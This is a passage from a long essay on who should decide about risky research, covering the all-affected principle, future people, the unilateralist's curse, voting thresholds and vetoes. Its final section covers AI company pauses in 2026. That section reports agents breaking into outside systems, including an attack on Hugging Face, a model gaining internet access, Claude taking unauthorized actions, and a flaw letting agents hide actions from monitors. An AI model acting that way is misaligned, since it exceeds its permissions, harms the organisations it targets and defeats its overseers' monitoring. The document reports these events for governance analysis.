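Being affected by a decision is a good reason to have a say in it. People who might harm someone should find out what the harm would be, and the person at risk often knows best. Giving more people a say also takes little away from the others, because a thousand more people can send in objections without silencing anybody. Fung and Gray count speaking at a council meeting, joining a protest and even a legal duty on officials to review how a decision affects outsiders as forms of having a say. A government could arrange most of this for foreigners without a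 world parliament.

Giving people a vote needs a stronger reason than giving them a hearing, because each new voter reduces the other voters' share of the decision and helps decide for them as well as for herself. Nozick's suitors could reasonably ask the woman to listen to them, but not to give them a vote on whom she marries.

A veto is even harder to justify, because it lets one party's interests defeat everyone else's combined. Under Brighouse and Fleurbaey's weighted majority, a group could block an experiment by itself only if it held at least half of the total stakes. The twenty laboratory workers' share is about 20,000 times too small.

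Individuals have some vetoes over research. A healthy volunteer can refuse to take part in a drug trial because it would use her body, even if thousands of patients would benefit and have far more at stake than she does. A people's claim to control its own land is a similar reason, and it does not depend on how much harm an experiment would do there. So most defensible vetoes seem to come from rights over something specific, such as a body or land, and being affected by the research is neither necessary nor sufficient for having a veto.

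A veto also protects only some of the people a decision affects. Someone who might die in a laboratory outbreak could use a veto to stop the experiment, but a patient who will die without a new treatment could not use one to make anyone carry out the research.

### Future people and future patients

People who inherit an edited gene have no say in the decision to edit it. Brighouse and Fleurbaey hold that everyone's interests should be effectively represented in proportion to their stakes, including the interests of people who cannot represent themselves. A trustee should hold those people's share of power, and should be whoever is most likely to judge their interests correctly. Brighouse and Fleurbaey doubt that parents are especially good judges of their children's long-term political interests, and they would entrust future generations to the electorate as a whole.

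Descendants could make up a large share of the people affected by a heritable edit. Suppose a child is born with one edited copy of a gene, and that she and every descendant who carries it have two children, each with an even chance of inheriting it. Each later generation will have one carrier on average, so after ten generations about ten people besides the child will have lived with the edit. The parents may be fit to decide for their daughter, but they have no particular insight into the interests of a descendant born two centuries later.

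In *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation Model of Democracy*, Tännsjö claims that we cannot affect distant future people at all, and that the all-affected principle therefore need not include them. Such claims usually rest on the non-identity problem. Almost any large decision changes who meets whom and when they have children, so different people will be born. Those people cannot say that another decision would have left them better off, because they would not have existed.

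Even if this argument is sound, it doesn't apply to the edited child. The embryo existed before the edit, so the edit can make that child's life better or worse. The argument applies better to her great-grandchildren, who might well not exist if she had lived a different life. But a scientist who introduced a painful hereditary disease would surely have done something wrong, even if no later sufferer could claim to be worse off as a result. A trustee could reasonably speak for whoever inherits the gene without knowing who they will be.

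A few countries have tried such trustees. Hungary's parliament elected a commissioner for future generations in 2008 and merged the office into that of a general ombudsman a few years later. Wales has a commissioner who advises public bodies but cannot overrule them. The Norwegian philosopher Kristian Skagen Ekeli has proposed letting a third of a parliament delay a law until after the next election if the law could seriously harm future generations. His proposal suits heritable editing fairly well, because a delay is less drastic than a permanent ban and gives the present public time to reconsider. The weakness of all these arrangements is that the living choose the trustee and can dismiss her when she becomes inconvenient, as the Hungarian case shows.

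Saunders's approach avoids this difficulty because it protects future people with limits rather than votes. A law could forbid anyone to start a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo unless earlier tests had met a fixed standard. An official could then enforce the law in court without claiming to know what people in 2200 would want. Living legislators would still have to set the standard, but they would be making a general rule before any particular clinic or couple had a stake in it.

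The people a halt would harm are often just as absent. Tuberculosis kills more than a million people a year, and most of those who will die of it ten years from now don't yet know they will catch it. Suppose a ban has only a 1-in-1,000 chance of delaying a vaccine by a year, and that the vaccine would prevent a tenth of these deaths. The ban would then cause at least 100 expected deaths, more than the virus experiment in the earlier example. Unlike a laboratory's neighbours, those future patients have no organisation and no reason to attend a hearing.

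When a scientist chooses to work on something else, the patients are like Nozick's suitors, who lose only a benefit that nobody owed them. The comparison is much less fair when a government forbids a willing scientist to develop a treatment that willing patients want, because the government is then interfering with both. The patients have at least a claim to a hearing, and somebody ought to be responsible for presenting their side when they cannot.

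### Two tests

The principles give noticeably different answers for heritable editing and for research that could start a pandemic.

| Principle | One couple's edited embryo | A virus experiment with a pandemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone possibly affected | The family and its descendants at least, and perhaps everyone | Everyone |
| Everyone subjected | People under the laws of the country where the clinic works | People under the laws of the country where the laboratory works |
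| Votes in proportion to stakes | Mostly the child and later carriers, through trustees | Almost entirely people who live far from the laboratory |
| Limits on permissible action | No vote for outsiders, but a limit on the risk to the child | No vote for outsiders, but a limit on the risk to strangers |

One edited embryo poses no physical danger to a stranger in another country, so any claim strangers have to be consulted must rest on something else. A disabled person may fear that society will provide less support for people like her once parents can edit her condition away. She has a real stake, but it comes from editing becoming common, much more than from a single birth. Other people believe that nobody should alter human heredity. They may be right, but if a moral belief about what others do were enough for a vote, strangers could also vote on whom a woman marries.

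So the case for asking the whole world is weak when the decision is about one licensed edit, but much stronger when it is about allowing the practice. Goodin's point about the ballot applies here too. A regulator who considers each couple separately will find only a handful of people affected each time, but after a thousand approvals will have decided for everybody without asking them. The international summits were therefore right to treat the first clinical uses as a question for society at large, even though the first child's birth would have harmed no one outside her family.

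With the virus, a single experiment exposes everyone, but not equally. If the disease killed 2% of people in countries with few hospitals and 0.5% in rich ones, a person in the poorer country would have four times as much at stake. Yet the rich country's government would usually approve and pay for the work, which the all-subjected principle would permit. This is the strongest reason to prefer some version of the all-affected principle for pandemic risks, at least for deciding who gets a say.

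Worldwide votes on single experiments are not feasible, but people from many countries could help set a limit on the risk that any laboratory may create. The global citizens' assembly that Dryzek and colleagues proposed for genome editing could be adapted for this. If the organisers chose its members by lot from everyone alive, they would not have to decide which peoples to include, although they would still have to decide who represents children and people not yet born.

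## How many must agree, and the arithmetic of permissions and vetoes

Even when people agree on who should take part in a decision about research, they still have to settle how many participants must say yes. The possible rules range from the loosest, under which one permission is enough for a project to go ahead, to the strictest, under which every participant has a veto. Research that can cross borders is already close to the loosest rule, since a company that wants to edit embryos needs only one country to allow it.

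### The unilateralist's curse

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, explain what can go wrong when one permission is enough. Suppose twenty countries could each cool the planet by spraying particles into the stratosphere, and each asks whether this would be good for the world. Nineteen decide against it. The twentieth rates the benefits more highly and starts spraying. The unilateralist's curse is that when any one of several well-meaning actors can go ahead alone, whoever most overrates the benefit decides for everyone.

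Many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, but it took only one. In 1859 a landowner called Thomas Austin did so, reportedly saying that a few rabbits could do little harm. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

The name comes from the "winner's curse" in auctions. If bidders' guesses about the value of a painting are right on average, the highest bidder has probably guessed too high and will overpay. Bostrom and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a project whose true value to the world, V, is negative. Each of N actors estimates V with a random error of her own. Let p be the chance that one actor's error is large enough to make the project look good. The chance that at least one of them thinks so, and goes ahead, is

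P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and V is −1, then p is about 16%. With four actors, P is about 50%. Nobody in the model is selfish, and the estimates are right on average. The project goes ahead too often because the actor with the most optimistic estimate decides, and a larger group is more likely to include someone very optimistic.

The same thing happens in reverse when any one actor can block a project, because the actor with the most pessimistic estimate then decides. In a Norse myth that Bostrom and colleagues retell, the goddess of the underworld will release the god Baldr if everything weeps for him, but a single giantess refuses. A treaty that every signatory must ratify can likewise fail because one of them refuses.

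### Ways to lift the curse

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone for the common good, or block others alone, should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the group's bias. The simplest way to do this is to share evidence and arguments before anyone acts. But sharing takes time, the actors may not know about each other, and the evidence may itself be dangerous, like a recipe for a more infectious virus. People may also still disagree after hearing the same evidence.

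Actors who cannot talk to each other can still correct their own estimates. A sensible bidder at an auction offers less than she thinks a painting is worth, because she will win only if everyone else values it less. A scientist should likewise ask what her project is probably worth if everyone else who could do it has decided against it. In one version of the model, where the projects' true values average zero and vary as much as the errors in the estimates, each of two actors should go ahead only if her estimate is above 0.54, and with four actors the threshold rises to about 1. Bostrom and colleagues admit that few people could do this calculation for a real project.

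The most practical suggestion in "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" is that people defer to the group when they act but keep their own opinions. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the bias, though it would leave everyone exposed to that person's mistakes. The paper instead recommends following existing laws and customs, or holding a majority vote among those able to act. If no vote is possible, each person could go ahead only if she thinks a majority would approve. As an example of people creating a joint procedure where none existed, the paper cites the biologists who halted recombinant DNA experiments in 1974. National law helps less, because the country most optimistic about a project is the most likely to allow it, so the curse reappears between countries.

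Bostrom and colleagues raise an objection to their own argument, which is that much progress came from people who defied nearly everyone around them. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. A forum essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, emphasizes this concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that acting alone may have been useful when most scholars deferred too much to authority. Scientists now win prizes for being first, so they may need less encouragement to act alone. The reply is speculative, but it is hard to rely on past successes when a single failure could start a pandemic.

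### Eleven jurisdictions

Suppose a laboratory proposes an experiment that would help or harm people in eleven jurisdictions, wherever it takes place. Each jurisdiction judges the proposal independently and gets it wrong 10% of the time.

If one permission is enough, a harmful project is stopped only when all eleven jurisdictions judge it correctly. If each independently has a 90% chance of doing so, the chance that all eleven do is 0.9^11, or about 31%, so the chance that the project goes ahead somewhere is about 69%. If any jurisdiction may veto, a good project needs all eleven to judge it correctly, so the chance that it is blocked is also about 69%. If a majority decides and everyone obeys, either mistake requires at least six jurisdictions to be wrong, which has a chance of about 0.03%.

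| Permissions needed | A harmful project goes ahead | A good project is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 11 | 69% | Almost never |
| 3 of 11 | 9% | Almost never |
| 6 of 11 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| 7 of 11 | 0.002% | 0.3% |
| 8 of 11 | 0.0001% | 2% |
| 9 of 11 | Almost never | 9% |
| 11 of 11 | Almost never | 69% |

The majority is over 300 times less likely to be wrong than a single jurisdiction. This is an instance of Condorcet's jury theorem, under which a majority vote becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows, provided that each voter is right more often than not and their errors are independent. A result this good should arouse some suspicion, and it depends on assumptions that real governments rarely meet.

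### Unequal harms

Allowing a dangerous experiment and blocking a useful one are seldom equally bad mistakes. A pandemic would usually be much worse than the loss of one useful experiment, so it makes sense to require more than a bare majority to approve an experiment that could cause a pandemic.

Suppose that harmful and good projects are equally common in the example. A project approved by six votes to five is then nine times as likely to be good as harmful, because the five pairs of opposite votes cancel out and leave one vote that is right nine times out of ten. Six votes are therefore enough unless the damage from a harmful project would be more than nine times the benefit from a good one. A seven-to-four vote leaves three votes after the others cancel out, so the odds are 9 × 9 × 9, or 729 to 1. A group should require eight votes only if the damage would be more than 729 times the benefit.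 Giving all eleven members a veto would be justified only if the damage were more than about 387 million times the benefit.

In *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, Weitzman (2012) argues for a supermajority rule on solar geoengineering because the two mistakes would do unequal harm. He calls geoengineering a "free driver" problem because spraying particles is so cheap that one country that felt threatened could do it for the whole world.

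### Shared errors

Independence is the most doubtful assumption. Eleven regulators may all read the same risk assessment, perhaps one the laboratory wrote. Eleven panels of chemists with the same training as Kate Adamala could easily all have missed the danger of mirror bacteria.

Suppose that 5% of the time all eleven jurisdictions make the same mistake because they rely on the same bad study. The rest of the time they err independently, at a rate that keeps each one's overall error rate at 10%. The chance that at least one permits a harmful project falls from 69% to about 48%, because their mistakes now tend to coincide. But the majority's error rate rises from 0.03% to about 5%, and requiring more votes hardly helps, since all eleven rely on the bad study. Even a unanimous yes would make the project only about ten times as likely to be good as harmful, compared with about 31 billion times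 if errors were independent.

Bostrom and colleagues claim only that a majority vote tends to reduce bias if people's biases are at least partly independent. A group that fears a very large harm may gain more from having a second team repeat the risk assessment with different methods than from a stricter voting rule.

### Dissenters who do not obey

Majority rule works in the example only if the minority obeys. If ten jurisdictions respect the vote and one always follows its own judgement, a harmful project goes ahead about 10% of the time, rising to 27% with three such jurisdictions. Disobedience matters less when the majority permits an experiment, because a jurisdiction that objects usually cannot stop it in someone else's laboratory.

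Bostrom and colleagues consider a country that wants to vote on a geoengineering project but will carry it out whatever the result. They think it may be unfair to let such a country influence others without making the same sacrifice. Excluding such countries from the vote might encourage some to accept the result, but it would not stop one that had already decided to go ahead.

Maggi and Morelli (2003), in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, study voting when nobody can force governments to comply. In their basic model, a joint action works only if every member takes part. The same is true of many research halts. For example, a pandemic can start in the one country that continues the research. Suppose a halt would give two countries a benefit of 1 unit each, but one would have to give up 0.5 and the other 1.2. Together they would gain 0.3, but the second country would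 lose 0.2. It will comply only if it expects to gain more than that from cooperating on later decisions.

Maggi and Morelli find that majority rule can work without enforcement if governments care enough about the future, often make decisions together and tend to agree. Payments to the losing side also help. Otherwise, the best rule that governments will obey is unanimity, because no government has to act against its own interest. In some intermediate cases, governments would use unanimity for high-stakes issues and majority rule for low-stakes ones.

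This result is discouraging for efforts to stop dangerous research. If a halt needs every government's agreement, any one of them can block it, and the research again needs only one government's permission. Governments are most likely to obey a unanimity rule, and least likely to accept a majority's decision when the stakes are high, but requiring unanimity for a halt produces the curse. A demand for "unanimity" is also ambiguous, because it protects people who fear an experiment if agreement is needed to permit it, and people who want to do the experiment if agreement is needed to forbid it.

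Real organisations also avoid binding members against their will. Gould's *What Consensus?* (2016) examined the rules of 219 international organisations and found a widespread and abrupt increase in consensus decision-making. This fits poorly with Maggi and Morelli's prediction that organisations move from unanimity to majority and never back, although consensus usually means that no member formally objects, which is not quite the same as a unanimous vote. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans found that organisations that decide by majority or weighted votes are more likely to give members a right to leave, which they see as insurance for weak states. In a treaty banning an experiment, this right would also let an outvoted country leave and lawfully resume the experiment.

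### The price of agreement

So far the participants have disagreed mainly about the facts. The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock started from people who want different things. In their account, *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* (1962), a person chooses a voting rule before she knows which decisions will come up, and weighs two costs:

- the cost of being outvoted, which falls as more people must agree and disappears under unanimity, because she can refuse anything that would hurt her
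- the cost of reaching agreement, which rises as more people must agree and rises very steeply near unanimity

She should choose the number of votes that minimises the sum of the two costs. The second cost rises so steeply because of hold-outs. If a decision needs six votes out of eleven, the others can replace a member who asks too much. If it needs all eleven, every vote is essential, so each member can demand most of the benefit in return for theirs. In another chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock mention towns where a fifth of the neighbouring owners can block a change in how someone may use a piece of land, and point out that getting the consent of 80% is much easier than getting the consent of 100%.

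Buchanan and Tullock see nothing special about a simple majority, and would use different rules for different decisions. If a decision could badly damage someone's rights, they expect people to insist on near-unanimity. Both sides in a dispute over research can appeal to this, since a neighbour can say that permission would endanger her life and a virologist can say that a ban would destroy her career. The theory works best when people cannot predict which side they will be on. A virologist voting on rules for virus research knows which side she will be on, so she will probably choose the rule that suits her.

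Posner and Sykes (2014) find in *Voting Rules in International Organizations* that all the main voting systems for states are unsatisfactory. They blame the great powers less than the difficulty of designing a rule that both allows efficient decisions and protects members' legitimate interests.

### Too many vetoes

The legal scholar Michael Heller studied what happens when too many people can say no. In the 1990s, shops in Moscow stood empty while traders crowded into street kiosks outside. In *The Tragedy of the Anticommons* he explains that several owners each had the right to keep others out of a shop, so nobody could use it unless the rest agreed. He calls such property an "anticommons". It goes unused, unlike a commons, such as a fishing ground open to everyone, which suffers from overuse.

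Heller and Rebecca Eisenberg applied the idea to medicine, arguing that more patents on basic biomedical research could lead to fewer useful drugs. A company that needs licences from eleven patent owners faces the same arithmetic as a project that needs eleven permissions. Its position is worse in one respect, because a patent owner may refuse a good project to get a higher price, while the jurisdictions in the example refuse one only by honest mistake. Heller's later essay, *Gridlock Economy*, cites a 2006 finding that people negotiate worse over an anticommons than over an identical problem presented as a commons.

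The many separate checks that the WHO committee proposed for genome editing could cause the same problem. If a good study has to pass five independent checks, each with a 10% chance of wrongly refusing it, about 41% of good studies will fail. Fewer will fail if researchers can take a refused study to another funder or ethics committee.

### Which rule suits which risk

If the harm stays where the research happens, each jurisdiction can decide for itself. A town that wrongly permits a local experiment bears the consequences. Other towns can learn from its mistake, but because the harm doesn't reach them, they don't have the same reason to demand a vote, let alone a veto.

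A majority is usually enough when harm would spread but people could undo it. Bostrom and colleagues note that the unilateralist's curse is milder for reversible actions, though people still waste effort undoing mistakes and can end up repeatedly reversing each other's decisions. A small release of particles into the stratosphere fits fairly well, since the particles fall out within a few years and a majority can stop the next release if the first goes badly.

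Research that could cause irreversible harm that spreads should be forbidden unless a supermajority approves it. If the warnings about mirror bacteria are right, making them falls into this category, because nobody could recall them once they had spread. A wrong refusal can also do irreversible harm, since people may die whom the research would have saved, but the group can reconsider the refusal when new evidence arrives. Giving every country a veto would make reconsideration nearly useless, because one stubborn or self-interested government could block the research for ever.

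A ban on irreversible harm also has to withstand repeated applications. If a single ministry with a 10% error rate hears a new application every year, and its errors are independent, it has a 69% chance of approving a harmful project within eleven years. Requiring eight votes out of eleven would keep the risk tiny over the same period, provided that the voters do not all rely on the same evidence and the outvoted countries obey. A group could reduce the danger of relying on the same evidence by hearing a new application only when the applicants have new evidence, and by having someone else check it. To make outvoted countries more likely to obey, it could pay them for some of what they give up, as Maggi and Morelli's model suggests.

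## Pauses at AI companies in 2026 and the calls for states to set the pace

In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers of artificial intelligence (AI), halted some of their own research, though no government had ordered them to. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* recounts that AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta entered outside organisations' systems without permission over the year, and that in one case, in July, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. By November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asking for a law that could stop any AI company, including his own.

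Building a large AI model is still research, because its makers do not know in advance what it will be able to do. The model first learns from a huge amount of text and other data, which is called pretraining. In reinforcement learning (RL), it then attempts tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. Staff test the model and use it inside the company before its public release. A company can halt any one of these stages and continue the others, so a "pause" may stop only part of the work.

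### What the companies halted

| Halt | What stopped | Reason given | What has happened since |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | RL training on models meant for release, for two weeks; its largest planned RL run, for longer | The attack on Hugging Face, and the hacking ability of a coming model called Astra | The large run restarted on 28 August |
| Anthropic, announced 31 August | Tests of unreleased models' hacking ability; higher-risk RL training, for several weeks | Incidents involving its own models | The tests and most of the training had resumed by the announcement |
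| OpenAI, 20 September | Training and testing of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access | Training resumed on 1 October |
| OpenAI, 28 September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Safety concerns among its researchers | OpenAI still cited it on 18 November as a model it was holding back |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks; general release of new models | No incident; a wish for higher safety standards | Pretraining is due to start in January |

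OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that its Astra model might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability defined in the company's safety rules. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model had reached that level. The rules required OpenAI to slow work on Astra until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI estimates that one of these safeguards, monitoring its models, takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running them.

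Anthropic had mostly ended its first pause before it told the public. In mid-August it said that its most capable models would need no pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August it disclosed in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning training for several weeks. The two statements may be consistent, since only some training stopped, but outsiders could not properly judge the first until they had read the second. Anthropic said it needed time to install real-time monitoring and strengthen its closed training environments, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

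OpenAI's September halt covered more work and ended sooner. It lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company had teams of its own agents search for ways out of its research systems, and fixed the weaknesses they found. EdexLive's *Rogue AI threat* (2026) reports that OpenAI now trains its most advanced models without live internet access.

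Outsiders can check little of this. In October METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) says that OpenAI told the evaluators it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but that the evaluators had not verified the repairs.

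According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Amodei said that no incident or specific concern prompted the November delay and that he would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January. Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026) reports that he also paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new model to help build later ones, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and competitors.

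In all five cases the company decided for itself. OpenAI was bound by rules, but it had written them and judged whether it had met them. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI names an internal safety advisory group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board that "may" review its decisions. The government's only role was to be informed. A White House official told Axios in August that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed" the administration of its plan to delay Astra.

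### Weaker and stronger than the halt of 1974

In 1974, biologists asked scientists throughout the world to halt some recombinant DNA experiments, whereas each of the 2026 halts bound only the company that announced it. A company can enforce its own halt more easily than the biologists could enforce their request, because its managers control the computers and can shut down a training run even if the researchers disagree. But if OpenAI stops, Anthropic can carry on. In August, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, spoke of an urgent need to prepare for similar development elsewhere, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

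Most American molecular biologists also depended on one funder, the NIH, which made the scientists' recommendations a condition of its grants. AI companies get their money from customers and investors. Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public on 19 November, eleven days before it announced its delay. Its share price rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Investors evidently did not see a six-week delay as a disaster, but one day's share price is weak evidence of how they would react to a year-long halt.

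The companies are also close rivals. Amodei says that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead could lose half of it in a six-week halt, but only about an eighth in an 11-day halt like OpenAI's. Long halts are therefore much harder than short ones, and short halts are weak evidence of whether a company would accept a long one.

Anthropic had promised to pause training if it could not make its models safe enough. In February 2026 it rewrote that policy and, as Semafor reported, would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The change is understandable, since stopping alone might let a less careful company take the lead. But in a close race no company has a significant lead, so if every company adopted this condition, none would have to stop. Anthropic is still willing to slow down, as the halts later that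 year show, but a company can release itself from such a promise when keeping it becomes a disadvantage.

OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint than the short training pauses. The company had the model and a commercial reason to release it, but held it back while its rivals were free to release theirs. However, it had another recent model to sell, so it gave up less than a company with only one product would have.

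A conference decided when the biologists could resume, but each AI company has decided for itself when its safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues for a stricter rule, under which developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any RL training run on the most advanced models. Ideally this documentation would become a "safety case", a full argument from evidence of the kind that other safety-critical industries use. An outside body would have a veto if it had to accept the safety case before training continued. If the company accepts its own safety case, the requirement is a useful discipline, but the company still decides whether to continue.

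### Calls for a limit on every company

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would significantly outperform all humans at essentially all mental tasks. Its signatories included the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They wanted the ban to last until there was broad scientific consensus that the work would be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The organisers of the 2015 genome-editing summit had set almost the same conditions, and neither they nor the statement named anyone to decide whether the public had agreed.

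Employees of AI companies asked for something more modest in July 2026, in an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", where the frontier means the most capable AI at any given time. Many Anthropic employees and some of its senior leaders signed the letter, which the company describes as a call for greater coordination on pacing. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, a post by the blogger thezvi, describes it as a call to prepare for a possible slowdown, and says that people then argued about when slowing down would be prudent and whether it made sense to prepare. Preparing seems easier to defend than slowing down, because companies that can't check on each other will find it hard to slow down together at short notice, and learning how to check doesn't commit anyone to stopping. The signatories deserve to be heard, as do the biologists who gave up work on mirror life, but neither group has the right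 to bind others.

Amodei took up the phrase two months later. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for slowing down: AI has begun to speed up the building of its successors, and the attack on Hugging Face showed what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over much of the internet and cause damage worth hundreds of billions of dollars. He proposes three steps:

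1. Every leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises and report incidents.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from governments.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, China above all.

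Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. The second is legally difficult because competition law generally forbids rival companies from agreeing to hold back their products. This gives the companies a good reason to want governments involved, apart from any question of legitimacy. Scientists who agree to postpone an experiment do not usually face this legal obstacle.

Amodei also explains why he thought the pause people called for in 2023 made little sense. The models of that time could not deceive anyone competently or carry out a cyberattack, so researchers could have learned little from them about controlling dangerous AI. He thinks today's models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. Even if he was right about the research, he overlooks other uses of the time. A government could have used three years to pass a law and recruit inspectors.

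Altman agreed that the industry should pace frontier development and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, endorsed the idea but expected research to continue while companies withheld new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Delaying only public access would leave much of the danger in place, because a misaligned model can do harm before its release. OpenAI's September halt involved a research model that the public had never used.

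In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) proposes principles for a law. It would require companies to assess risks and accept independent testing and embedded evaluators, and it would limit how fast AI can improve itself. It would also block the training or deployment of models above certain capability thresholds unless safety had improved to match. Companies could not lift this veto themselves. Amodei still considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

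Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose that the United States and China lead a group of countries in a general halt to dangerous AI advances. These countries would cap the size of training runs and ban dangerous research, while people kept access to today's safe applications. Because the two governments distrust each other, much of the proposal concerns how each could verify that the other was complying. The plan would address the main weakness of company pauses, but it needs the agreement of two governments that have so far shown little wish to slow down.

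### How governments have answered

President Trump rejected the slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. On 29 September he nevertheless signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. Amodei says the accord supports steps similar to his embedded evaluators. Trump called it morally binding, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A company that broke it would risk embarrassment and perhaps the president's anger, though how serious a threat that anger is may depend on who is president.

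Congress could provide a firmer legal basis for pauses. Rep. Lieu's office has publicised a proposed AI Kill Switch Act, one of several responses to the summer's incidents, but the companies' pauses did not depend on any such law.

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has had the legal power to enforce the duties that the EU's AI Act places on developers of general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, and order a developer to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. An elected parliament and national governments approved these powers, which apply to American companies that want European customers.

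These powers apply more to products than to research, however. The Act largely exempts research and development done before a model reaches the market. The Commission could keep a dangerous model from Europeans, but it probably could not stop a company from training one in California and using it only in its own offices.

After Trump met President Xi Jinping in September, the United States and China agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and a continuing dialogue. Washington calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while Beijing's statement calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The channel could prevent one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it does not limit which AI systems either country may train.

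### What the public has been asked

Surveys suggest that most Americans would accept slower progress. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly, and 9% preferred speed. The Future of Life Institute published a survey with its statement that year, in which 64% thought that nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it was provably safe and controllable. The institute campaigns for a ban, so I would treat its survey with some caution. Gallup's similar result is more convincing because its partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, wants the United States to stay ahead in technology.

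Both surveys predate the events of 2026, and neither establishes how long a halt people would accept. Someone can want safety rules and still oppose a two-year pause if China does not pause too. A government that wants to regulate can cite the answers as support, but it cannot use them to decide where to set a threshold.

A citizens' assembly could consider such questions. In 2024 Belgium's government convened a panel of 60 people, chosen by lot, to discuss AI in Europe, but the panel could only make recommendations. No assembly appears to have taken part in the decisions at OpenAI or Anthropic, and it is hard to see how one could have. The Cambridge board of 1976 took about four months to reach its conclusions, while OpenAI's September halt lasted 11 days. Citizens would have to decide in advance what should trigger a halt and what evidence should end it, and leave the daily decisions to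 inspectors.

Amodei writes that society "must have a say" in how people use AI, and that slowing down would give it time to deliberate. In his three steps, evaluators, companies and governments do the work, and the public acts only through its governments. That division is reasonable in a democracy, but people in countries without AI companies would have no government involved unless the third step included many countries besides the United States and China.

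### Slower cures, foreign rivals and rules written by incumbents

Amodei also makes much of the case against delay. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. If a complete cure for tuberculosis alone came six weeks later, over 100,000 more people would die. But a six-week pause in training would probably delay a cure by much less than six weeks, because scientists can keep using existing models and a new drug still needs years of trials. A halt of several years could delay cures far longer, which would give patients a strong claim to be heard.

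The argument that rivals would catch up is harder to answer. Amodei wants to gain a year or two, but says that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. If only the Americans slowed down, they could lose their whole lead within that time. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he therefore wants to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China while also seeking its cooperation on safety.

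These two aims conflict. Alberto quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which accused Amodei of trying to hold China back through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies". The newspaper has an obvious interest in saying so, but a Chinese official could sincerely doubt a proposal for a joint slowdown that would leave the United States permanently ahead. China would have more reason to agree if the limits bound American companies just as tightly and Chinese inspectors could confirm that they did.

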